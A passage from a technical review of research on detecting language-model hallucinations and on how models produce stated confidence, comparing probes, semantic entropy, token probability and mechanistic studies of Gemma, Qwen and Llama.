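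Some test sets also leak the answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. Four of the datasets put a right and a false answer in the prompt. On one of them, a score that only compared the wording of the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. A probe scored 0.96 on that dataset, but 0.62 when a model wrote its own answers instead.

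On HaluBench, which does not put both answers in the prompt, two kinds of supervised probe reached 0.91. P(True) reached 0.60, output probability 0.56, and a method that compares ten samples 0.54. The probes' lead is less decisive than it looks, because the wording baseline reached 0.77. The paper describes the answers as freely generated, yet it lists one fixed set of 500 labelled answers for all twelve models it tested, so the models were probably reading text they had not written. That would put output probability and sampling at a disadvantage, because they measure a model's uncertainty about its own answer.

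### The methods side by side

The table gives AUROCs from three studies, each of which ran several methods on the same questions. Figures are comparable only within a column. The first column averages over six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The second gives results for Llama 3.1 8B and then Mistral 7B, using the language-model judge's labels. The third is for Qwen3-14B on questions about named things.

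| Method | Access | Extra cost per question | Earliest reading | Farquhar and colleagues | *The Illusion of Progress* | Xi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | Hidden states, labelled questions | Almost none | Before the answer | 0.69 | – | 0.91 |
| Output probability | Token probabilities | None | During the answer | – | 0.78 / 0.64 | – |
| Semantic entropy | Text | Ten answers and their grouping | After sampling | 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.73 | – |
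| P(True), with sampled answers | Token probabilities, some labelled examples | Ten answers and one check | After sampling | 0.70 | – | – |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | With the answer | – | – | 0.81 |
| Answer length | Text | None | After the answer | – | 0.67 / 0.69 | – |

The two probe figures come from very different conditions. Xi and colleagues trained their probe on 25 times as many questions as Farquhar and colleagues had per question set, and the Xi probe read the hidden state after the model had finished reasoning. A semantic entropy probe needs the same access to the model as a correctness probe, uses the same compute and runs at the same point, but it doesn't need labelled answers.

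*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with Bayesian statistics and matches the performance of earlier estimators with 41% fewer samples on average. The original method uses ten answers per question, so this reduction would still leave about six.

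## How is stated confidence produced, and what does it leave out?

In Gemma 3 27B, the most closely studied model, stated confidence comes largely from an evaluation of the finished answer. The evaluation appears in the hidden state of the token right after the answer, and later layers read it out when the prompt asks for a rating. That hidden state holds more information than the rating conveys. Ratings are also often far too high, especially in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

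### Two hypotheses

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two hypotheses about when a model computes its confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes it only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model computes an estimate as it completes the answer, stores it in a hidden state and retrieves it later.

Gemma first answered a set of trivia questions. A second prompt then showed each question with Gemma's answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to choose one of ten confidence phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), without reasoning. The prompt ended in a colon, and the hidden state at that colon produced the rating.

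The hidden state at the line break before the request for a rating can't depend on that request, because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. If that state contains an estimate of confidence, the model computed it without using the request.

### Locating the stored estimate

For the steering test, the researchers computed a direction v as the difference between the average hidden states of the 25 answers with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were right, so v could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled v to 6% or 15% of the hidden state's length, whereas the steering vectors in the name-recognition experiments were about twice that length. Adding v at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, the effects were largest at layers 30 to 35. Steering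 the token just after the line break had no effect.

The patching test used 200 answers with high ratings. The researchers replaced the initial vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, so the model no longer had access to its answer, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at one token in one layer and measured

recovery = (rating after restoring − rating without the answer) / (original rating − rating without the answer)

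Restoring the hidden state at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, and restoring the state at the next token recovered none. Restoring the state at the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the output is computed directly from that state.

The line break might store the answer itself rather than an estimate of its quality. To check, the researchers copied the hidden state at the line break from one question to another, using pairs matched for question and answer length. Copying the state from a low-rated answer to a high-rated one lowered the rating, and copying it the other way raised the low-rated answer's rating. These shifts were larger than those from swapping states between answers with similar ratings, and they were largest at layer 26.

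### How the estimate reaches the rating

The researchers also blocked attention between chosen tokens across 12 consecutive layers at a time, using a shorter prompt in which they asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to the question and answer | About 10%, same as the control | – |
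| Final colon to the line break | About 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break to the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer had no more effect than a control that blocked its attention to the token after the line break. The model therefore does not seem to compute confidence at the colon directly from the question and answer. Information moves from the answer to the line break first, then from the line break to the colon several layers later.

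Stated confidence does not come only from the estimate stored at the line break. In the original prompt, more than 100 tokens separate the line break from the colon, and blocking the direct connection between the two had no effect, probably because the estimate travels through the tokens in between. Preventing every later token from attending to the line break changed 20% of the ratings. Preventing every later token from attending to the last answer token changed 50%, but only 20% when the line break could still attend to it. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call cached retrieval the dominant pathway but allow that there may be others.

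The set-up also limits the claim that the estimate forms automatically. In the run that produced the answers, the model saw the rating instructions before the question. The second prompt began by describing the answer as one the model had given earlier, which may encourage an evaluation. Neither run shows what the hidden state at the line break contains in an ordinary conversation where nobody mentions confidence or earlier answers.

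### Why stated confidence differs from the pre-answer signal

The hidden state at the last token before the answer produces the answer's first word, but steering it, restoring it or averaging it out had no effect on the ratings. A linear readout there explained about 20% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 75% at the line break. Stated confidence therefore depends mainly on a later evaluation than the one a pre-answer probe reads. The pre-answer signal could still contribute by another path, because the answer tokens and the line break can attend directly to the name in the question, where recognition first appears.

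The rating reflects more than token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variation in ratings. Adding the line-break state explained a further 38 percentage points, in an analysis fitted differently from the one that gave 75%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, average token probability predicted correctness slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71).

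*CALIBER* (2026), which trains reasoning models to state confidence, also treats confidence before and after answering as different quantities, with a different training target for each. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked open and closed models for their confidence before and after answering, on 1,800 questions per subject area. Confidence stated after answering was better calibrated and predicted correctness better in nearly all settings, but usually by a modest amount. The gains were largest in mathematics, where much of the computation happens after the model has read the question.

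### First-order and second-order confidence

If the line break holds an evaluation of the answer, it might also help a model catch its own mistakes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, using a distinction from research on human and animal decisions. In a first-order system, the signal that selects an answer also sets the confidence in it. For a language model, that signal is token probability. In a second-order system, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation, which can disagree with the answer. Similarly, a person may fail to recall a country's capital and still recognise that a suggested city is wrong.

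A first-order system can get some warning of its own errors from token probability, since even the most probable answer may have a probability of only 20%. In the same experiment, average token probability predicted whether Gemma's first answer was right with an AUROC of 0.76, and stated confidence reached 0.74. The paper therefore goes too far in arguing that a first-order system cannot detect its own errors. Its argument is that a model that always picks the most probable token never has a more probable alternative. The better test of a second-order system is whether its evaluation predicts anything that token probability does not.

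Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and rated its confidence. In a second step, it saw each answer again and marked it correct (Y) or incorrect (N). In a third, it gave a new answer. In the second step, it marked 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

In a typical batch of 1,000 answers, 755 would be right and 245 wrong. Gemma would answer "yes" for about 740 of the right ones and 167 of the wrong ones, so a "yes" would be correct about 82% of the time, not much better than the 75.5% without any check. It would answer "no" for about 78 wrong answers and 15 right ones, so a "no" would be correct about 84% of the time but would identify fewer than a third of the errors.

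Gemma may accept its own errors partly because it favors its own answers. GPT-4o wrote wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions, and these were presented to Gemma as someone else's. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the on-topic but clearly wrong ones, and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own errors on the same questions. But Gemma's own errors come only from questions it got wrong, while the invented answers also covered the many questions it could answer. When it replaced an invented answer, the replacement was right 83% to 89% of the time. The gap may therefore reflect missing knowledge as much as a preference for its own answers.

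### Predicting which errors the model will catch and fix

The researchers tried to predict which of Gemma's 1,764 wrong answers it would reject. Token probability was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53. Stated confidence reached 0.703, and the two combined reached 0.715. A linear probe on the layer-30 hidden state at the line break reached 0.958.

That last figure measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's own yes-or-no verdict, not whether the answer is right. All the answers in this test were wrong, and even a perfect probe would mark about two thirds of them as answers that Gemma will confirm. The result shows that the verdict is largely settled at the line break, before the model has read the request to check, and that the rating conveys only part of the information about the verdict available there.

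Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it rejected and 27% of the ones it confirmed. About a third of the changes produced a right answer, and overall accuracy rose to 79.2%. Stated confidence, token probability and the strength of Gemma's verdict together scored 0.475 at predicting which of the 856 changed wrong answers would become right, no better than guessing. The line-break probe scored 0.614, which is statistically above chance but weak. A control classifier that used only the wording and length of the question and answer scored 0.585 at predicting whether the second answer would be right. The paper does not state whether the control used the same 856 cases. If it did, most of the probe's small advantage over guessing could come from wording and length.

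The causal tests suggest that the line break contributes to the verdict. Replacing the answer tokens with averages nearly eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and restoring the line break at layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. Averaging out the line break alone changed nothing. In the middle layers, however, averaging out both the line break and the last answer token reduced the ability more than averaging out the last answer token alone, so the two tokens seem to hold overlapping copies of the evaluation.

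The verdict also reflects more than how well the model knows the subject. The researchers estimated that knowledge from the share of right answers among 20 samples, following Kadavath and colleagues. Predicting a changed answer from this estimate and the behavioural signals gave an AUROC of 0.919, and adding the line-break probe raised it to 0.958.

### Which findings replicate

The error-detection results also hold in a smaller model and, with differences, on a second task, MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers kept only the "neutral" cases, because Gemma almost never revised the others. Each cell in the last two rows gives the AUROC of the behavioural signals, then that of the line-break probe.

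| | Gemma 3 27B, trivia | Qwen 2.5 7B, trivia | Gemma 3 27B, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers confirmed | 98% | 95% | 55% |
| Wrong answers confirmed | 68% | 50% | 34% |
| Predicting the verdict on wrong answers | 0.715 / 0.958 | 0.646 / 0.917 | 0.567 (stated confidence only) / 0.813 |
| Predicting which changed answers become right | 0.475 / 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.679 | 0.512 / 0.862 |

A probe trained on MNLI verdicts also worked on trivia (0.934), but one trained on trivia worked poorly on MNLI (0.587). Probes for successful corrections scored close to chance when transferred in either direction, so what they detect appears to be specific to the task.

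The stored-estimate findings for Gemma also appeared with a 0-to-100 scale, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, where steering had weaker effects. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral, restoring and swapping the line-break state changed confidence ratings as in Gemma, but averaging that state out had no effect. Information about confidence built up across Magistral's written reasoning, so the model could probably retrieve it from elsewhere. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which leaves little variation to study. The researchers did not test small changes of wording or instructions to sound more or less sure.

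### Correctness or readiness to commit

The rating may not be only an evaluation of correctness. A later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), studied eight set-ups of seven models, including Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Across 46 comparisons, stated confidence predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. In models answering without reasoning, the part of the rating that token probability could not account for had a median AUROC of 0.49 for correctness, which is about chance. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer had an AUROC of about 0.94 for predicting whether the model would stand by its answer and 0.66 for predicting correctness.

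So the line-break state holds information beyond token probability, but much of it concerns the model's readiness to keep its answer. This fits the earlier study, where the probe predicted Gemma's verdicts much better than it predicted successful corrections. In reasoning models, though, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons. This fits what Xi and colleagues found for Qwen3-14B on trivia.

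### Why the ratings are too high

Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for a number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or above. They also offered the models a bet that gave 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. If p is the chance of being right, answering pays off when

p − 2(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > 2/3

A model that acted on a stated confidence of 90% would always answer, but the models passed 26.8% of the questions where they stated 90% or more. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit that includes Gemma 3 4B, found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy on the same questions.

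Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that push ratings up. They used Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured the push towards high ratings at the last prompt token, just before the model writes its number:

preference = average score of high numbers (70 to 99) − average score of low numbers (0 to 30)

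The scores are the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. The researchers then took wrong answers with high ratings and replaced each with the right answer, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. In one group of cases, the preference for high numbers fell sharply, which means the models had been more confident in their own wrong answer than in the right one. The researchers traced which connections between components accounted for the fall.

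A small part of each network produced most of the effect. In Qwen, 2,000 to 3,000 of about 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce 70% of it, and removing the top 3,000 in either model eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across question sets. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with nine of the ten most important components shared between two question sets.

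To test whether these components respond to truth, the researchers tried other replacements on Qwen2.5 3B. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| The right answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
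| An unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer lowered the preference by about the same amount whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd. These components therefore seem to add confidence to whatever the model has answered, largely regardless of whether it is true.

The result covers only cases that the researchers selected because the right answer lowered the rating. In other cases the right answer raised it, and the ten most important components in those cases did not overlap with the ten in the selected cases. So ratings can respond to correctness through other parts of the network. The finding is therefore compatible with a stored evaluation like Gemma's, which may feed into the rating while a separate bias pushes most ratings up. Nobody has tested both mechanisms in the same model.

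Weakening the push made the ratings better calibrated. Steering ten components reduced the ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5 3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama 3.2 3B. The gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller. Platt scaling, a standard formula fitted to labelled answers, gave a lower error than steering in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report between the two. They did not report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether steering made the ratings any better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

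They suggest that chat training, which rewards answers people like, strengthens the bias, but they studied only chat models. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B but could not because the base model used only two of the five confidence labels, "certain" and "no idea".

### Training a model to give better ratings

If the hidden states already contain the missing information, training might teach the model to use it in its ratings. Cacioli (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, with a preregistered plan and success criteria. Before training, 97.7% of the model's ratings were at the ceiling, and they predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.554. A probe on the hidden state at the last answer token reached 0.805 at the last layer and 0.837 at a middle layer.

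Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and turned the number of right answers into a target rating, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The target requires a reference answer for each question and measures accuracy, although the paper calls it self-consistency. It is closer to the success rate estimated by Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) score than to agreement between samples. A model that gave the same wrong answer all ten times would be perfectly consistent but get a target of 5%.

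The registered plan failed. It kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model could fit them by always stating high confidence. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points. Under the registered rules, the study should have stopped there.

After seeing the results, Cacioli changed the training set to all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, above the 0.701 obtained from the spread of the first token's probabilities. A control model trained on shuffled targets reached 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. The model still almost always gave a rating of 5% or 95%. Of 1,000 test answers, 494 received 5%, of which 22% were right, and 498 received 95%, of which 77% were right. The model had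 answered most of the training questions right either every time or never, so the targets included few examples of intermediate confidence.

The model's trivia accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Because the training taught answers and ratings together, some of the higher AUROC may come from changes in the answers. The study covers one small model trained with one random seed. On multiple-choice questions absent from the training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

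## Does the signal track truth, recall or the difficulty of the question?

On factual questions, the pre-answer signal mostly tracks how strongly a model recalls something about the subject, and in mathematics it mostly tracks the difficulty of the problem. There is little evidence that hidden states indicate that an upcoming answer is false, and the errors that probes miss most often are those that come from a strong but wrong association. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with a few checks on models of 32 to 72 billion.

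### Three readings and their predictions

Suppose a probe at the last prompt token predicts a model's errors with an AUROC of 0.80. On the truth reading, the hidden state represents that the coming answer will be false. On the recall reading, it represents how much the model has retrieved about the subject, and wrong answers score low because they often follow weak retrieval. On the difficulty reading, the probe has only learned which questions the model tends to get wrong, so a predictor without access to the model's internals would work almost as well.

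| Test | Truth | Recall | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer built on a strong association with a famous name | The probe catches it | The probe scores it like a right answer | The probe misses it, because the question looks easy |
| A classifier that sees only the question | Clearly worse than the probe | Somewhat worse | About as good |
| Another model's hidden state for the same question | Clearly worse | Worse on facts the two models remember differently | About as good |

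A single probe can track more than one of truth, recall and question difficulty, because it is trained to use anything in the hidden state that helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Sorting wrong answers by what produced them

Cheang and colleagues tested the recall reading most directly. They sorted wrong answers by how much each depended on the name in the question. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but lived for years in Chicago, so a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". That answer is false, but it comes from a real association. For an obscure name such as Brenda Johnston, the model might write "Portland" even though nothing in its weights links the two.

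The test used 12,293 prompts about people in Wikidata, each asking for a father, mother, spouse or date of birth. It excluded facts such as citizenship, which a model can often guess from the name alone.

For each prompt, they recorded the model's probabilities for the next token, P. They then blocked attention to the name, so that later tokens could not draw on it, and recorded the new probabilities, Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two are:

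JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap. It would be large if blocking the name cut the probability of "Chicago" from 0.80 to 0.05, but close to zero if "Portland" fell from 0.06 to 0.05. The cut-off was the average divergence among the model's right answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated, and those below it as unassociated.

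LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated. The proportion was similar for Mistral 7B. It depends heavily on how well known the person in the question is. For questions about the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated. For those with the most, the figures were 34% and 14%, so about three errors in ten were associated. Users who mostly ask about well-known people will see more associated errors than the overall count suggests.

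The researchers then tested how well five signals separated each kind of error from right answers. For each kind of error, they trained the probes on 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers and tested on 200 of each. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last prompt token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
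| Hidden state at the last prompt token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Output probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

On Mistral 7B, the best probe scored 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones. Agreement among five sampled answers from LLaMA also scored lower for associated errors, at 0.62 compared with 0.84 for unassociated ones.

The gap also appeared when the researchers trained LLaMA to decline questions. They gave it 1,000 errors of one kind, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers to keep. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined questions that led to associated errors about as often (28%) as questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

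### Is the sorting circular?

Cheang and colleagues used attention to the name to sort errors into associated and unassociated, so attention would be expected to separate the two groups afterwards. They acknowledge this, and reply that they also disturbed the hidden states of the name and of the last prompt token, which they had not used for the sorting. Right answers and associated errors again changed a lot, and unassociated errors changed much less.

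This reply is only partly convincing. Information about the name reaches later tokens only through attention, so an error that persists when attention is blocked will usually persist when the name is disturbed too. Measurements that involve no intervention are better evidence. In the middle layers, the hidden states of names that led to unassociated errors were about 5% shorter than those of names that led to right answers, while those of names that led to associated errors were about the same length as for right answers. At layer 25, the last-prompt-token states for unassociated errors remained fairly similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.5 (1 means the vectors point the same way). The average was 0.2 for right answers and associated errors, because information about each person had moved the states apart. The page-view figures support the same conclusion.

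The cut-off between the two kinds of error is the average dependence on the name among right answers, so every associated error depends on the name more than a typical right answer does. A pure measure of recall strength therefore could not flag these errors. The unassociated group contains all other errors, from blind guesses to those with nearly average dependence on the name. The two kinds are better understood as ends of a scale than as separate types.

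The AUROC of 0.69 at the last prompt token is still above chance, so the signal may not be recall strength alone. The rest could reflect falsehood, or it could reflect the kind of fact requested if, for instance, LLaMA gets birth dates wrong more often than spouses. The probe also read only the last layer, and studies that compare layers often find more signal in earlier ones.

### What the question alone reveals

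Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how far question difficulty could explain the signal. They passed each question through a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Without access to Llama's internals, the classifier reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six question sets.

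A question's topic alone can predict errors, since a model may be strong in science and weak in history. The number of possible answers can too, because a question with two is easier to get right by luck. Faulty labels can also make errors predictable. One question set accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he worked in several, so some right answers count as errors, and these mislabelled answers cluster in certain kinds of question.

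The researchers then removed two of these shortcuts where the data allowed it. They dropped the two-choice questions from Mintaka and split all three datasets so that no subject area appeared in both training and test. The table compares the text classifier with a small neural network on Llama's hidden states.

| Question set | Text only | Hidden states | Text only, after controls | Hidden states, after controls |
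|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka (short facts) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Much of the apparent success on ParaRel and Explain came from recognising the topic. Llama 3 70B showed the same drop on ParaRel, from 0.90 to 0.69. Hidden states kept a lead of 0.07 to 0.13 over the text classifier in all three sets, which the difficulty reading does not predict. Seo and colleagues treat that lead as the part specific to the model:

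model-specific part ≈ AUROC(hidden states) − AUROC(question text)

The lead may overstate that part, because a tiny encoder will miss signs of difficulty that a larger model would detect. Hidden states were also not the best source on the two short-answer sets after the controls. When the prompt told Llama to answer in one word, its first-token probabilities reached 0.73 on ParaRel and 0.76 on Mintaka.

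Page views alone predicted unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did, and in one setting a good popularity measure came close to KEEN. Removing the effect of prompt length only slightly reduced the code probe's performance on Qwen3-4B. Each surface property explains part of the signal, and popularity probably explains the most on factual questions.

### Does a model's own state predict its errors best?

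If a model's hidden state holds privileged information, meaning information that only this model has, it should predict the model's errors better than a comparable model's hidden state for the same question. A model of similar size is a fairer comparison than a tiny encoder because its hidden state also contains a lot of information about which questions are hard. Ji and colleagues had already found that transfer from Mistral 7B to Llama 2 7B reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggested that the advantage of using a model's own hidden state might be small.

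Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this test with Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. Each model answered every question. The researchers then trained logistic-regression probes on the hidden state at the question's final token to predict one target model's success, using either the target's own states or another model's. They measured

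gap = AUROC(own states) − AUROC(best other model's states)

They also included an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, built to represent text, as an outside reader. In a further test they added Qwen3 32B.

On the full test sets, the gap was close to zero for nearly every model and task. Gemma had a small lead on factual questions, but its states were usually also the best outside predictor of the other two models' success. Gemma's states therefore seem to represent questions better in general.

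The gap may be near zero because no model has privileged information, or because each model has some but the models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions, so that one model's private signal works almost as well for another. The models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained on all the questions but tested only on those where one of the two models was right and the other wrong. The table gives the gap at each model's best layer, with Qwen3 32B included among the rivals.

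| Target model | Trivia, all questions | Trivia, where models disagree | MATH, all questions | MATH, where models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.031 | +0.081 | −0.004 | +0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | +0.030 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005 | +0.039 | +0.004 | +0.011 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.001 | +0.012 | −0.016 | +0.001 |

In the main analysis, which left out Qwen3 32B, a model's own states had a statistically significant lead over other models' states in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. The lead was near zero in the lowest layers, emerged at around layers 10 to 15, and grew towards the top. This matches the role of the middle layers in factual recall. On mathematics there was no lead at any layer. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, other models' states usually did better, although that comparison had only 142 to 216 questions per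 pair of models.

The lead on factual questions is real but very small. The researchers also report each gap as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, and those shares imply that the models' own states reached an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.61 on the trivia questions where models disagree. Using only these questions also puts the other model's states at a disadvantage. If they show that the other model will succeed, the target by definition failed, so a probe that relies on that signal makes the wrong prediction. The gap therefore shows that model-specific information exists, but it doesn't measure what a warning system would gain from using it. On ordinary questions, the gain over a good outside model was about zero for three of the four targets.

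Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the comparison with larger models by fine-tuning them to predict success on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. Given only the question, Llama 3 70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These results are weak evidence against privileged information because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model.

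When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen judged both models better than Llama did, probably because it has learned more of the right answers. A single 8-billion-parameter model trained on the past answers of eight models also did better than separate predictors each trained on one model. On Gemma 3 27B's answers, its AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.811 for the predictor trained only on Gemma. Learning which questions models get wrong mattered more than matching the predictor to its target model.

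Studies of what models report about themselves have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about their own behaviour, and each judged claims about itself no better than the other model did after training on the same data. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a linear probe on the initial word vectors matched the models' own performance in the tests it examined. But *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that models without special training generally estimated their own output probabilities better than other models did. These tests measure reports rather than hidden states, and a model could hold private information that it cannot put into words.

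Once the answer is written, another model's hidden states can be an even better signal, because that model can read the answer. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes on an observer model's hidden states detected claims in other models' writing that the supplied documents did not support. Leaving a writing model out of the probe's training data lowered AUROC by about 0.02. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, a probe's verdict on some answers barely changed when the researchers removed the question. For those answers, the probe relies on something in the wording that any capable reader could also use. For others, the verdict changed a lot, so the probe also depends on how the model got from the question to the answer.

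### Confident errors

If the signal tracks recall, some false answers should come with normal-looking hidden states. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looks for the equivalent in model outputs, where a model has the right fact but gives a wrong answer with apparent confidence.

The researchers first kept only questions that a model answered correctly every time, once with its most probable tokens and five times with random sampling. They then put each question inside a short framing, in which either a child asks for help with a school project or a student called Bob has to answer questions on a hard test. They counted wrong answers to the framed questions as errors despite knowledge. They measured certainty in three ways (the first token's probability, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy) and chose the cut-off for each that best separated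 right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the cut-off for certainty in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Chat training made the models more certain of their errors. About 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the chat version. Gemma 2 27B was as certain of its errors as Gemma 2 9B, or slightly more certain.

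The confident errors don't seem to come from the framings alone. The student framing might lead a model to play someone who gets things wrong, since it says that most people score badly and that a guess is better than no answer. But for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, 27% of the confident errors found under either framing appeared under both, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. *HACK* (2025) also induced errors despite knowledge, using more natural prompts that a separate check rated as neutral in tone.

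Simhi and colleagues did not read hidden states, so their results don't show whether a probe would catch these errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* comes closer to testing this. It counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples all meant the same wrong thing. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, a probe on the answer's last token separated right answers from ordinary errors with an AUROC of 0.93, and from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.79. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.92 on ordinary errors to 0.52 on self-consistent ones.

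A second model's hidden states help detect self-consistent errors, which a model repeats every time it answers a question, because the second model often doesn't repeat the same errors. Only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same error every time also led Llama 3.1 70B to repeat that error. On science questions, Qwen2.5 7B's own states scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors, while Llama 3.1 70B's states, after reading the same answers, scored 0.874. The larger model probably did better because it often recalls the right fact.

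In at least one test of stronger models, most errors also came on questions where the model knew the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave models questions with two candidate answers about scientists, and asked separately about the fact that rules out one candidate and the fact that fits the other. A Claude model answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the items, yet chose the wrong candidate on 19% of those. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. The error rate on the remaining items works out to about 40%, so knowing the facts helps a lot, but a measure of recall alone would miss most of the errors.

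### Which reading fits which error

The best case for the truth reading is evidence that models often hold the right answer while writing a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this on questions about people and things of varying fame, using models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the last prompt token, they checked whether the middle layers favoured the first token of the right answer over the first tokens of up to eight answers to similar questions. In a substantial share of failures they did, under three different decoding methods, even though another token won at the end. What decides the outcome is the margin:

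margin = final score of the right token − final score of its strongest rival

In most of the models, raising the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers made that token rank first in most failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

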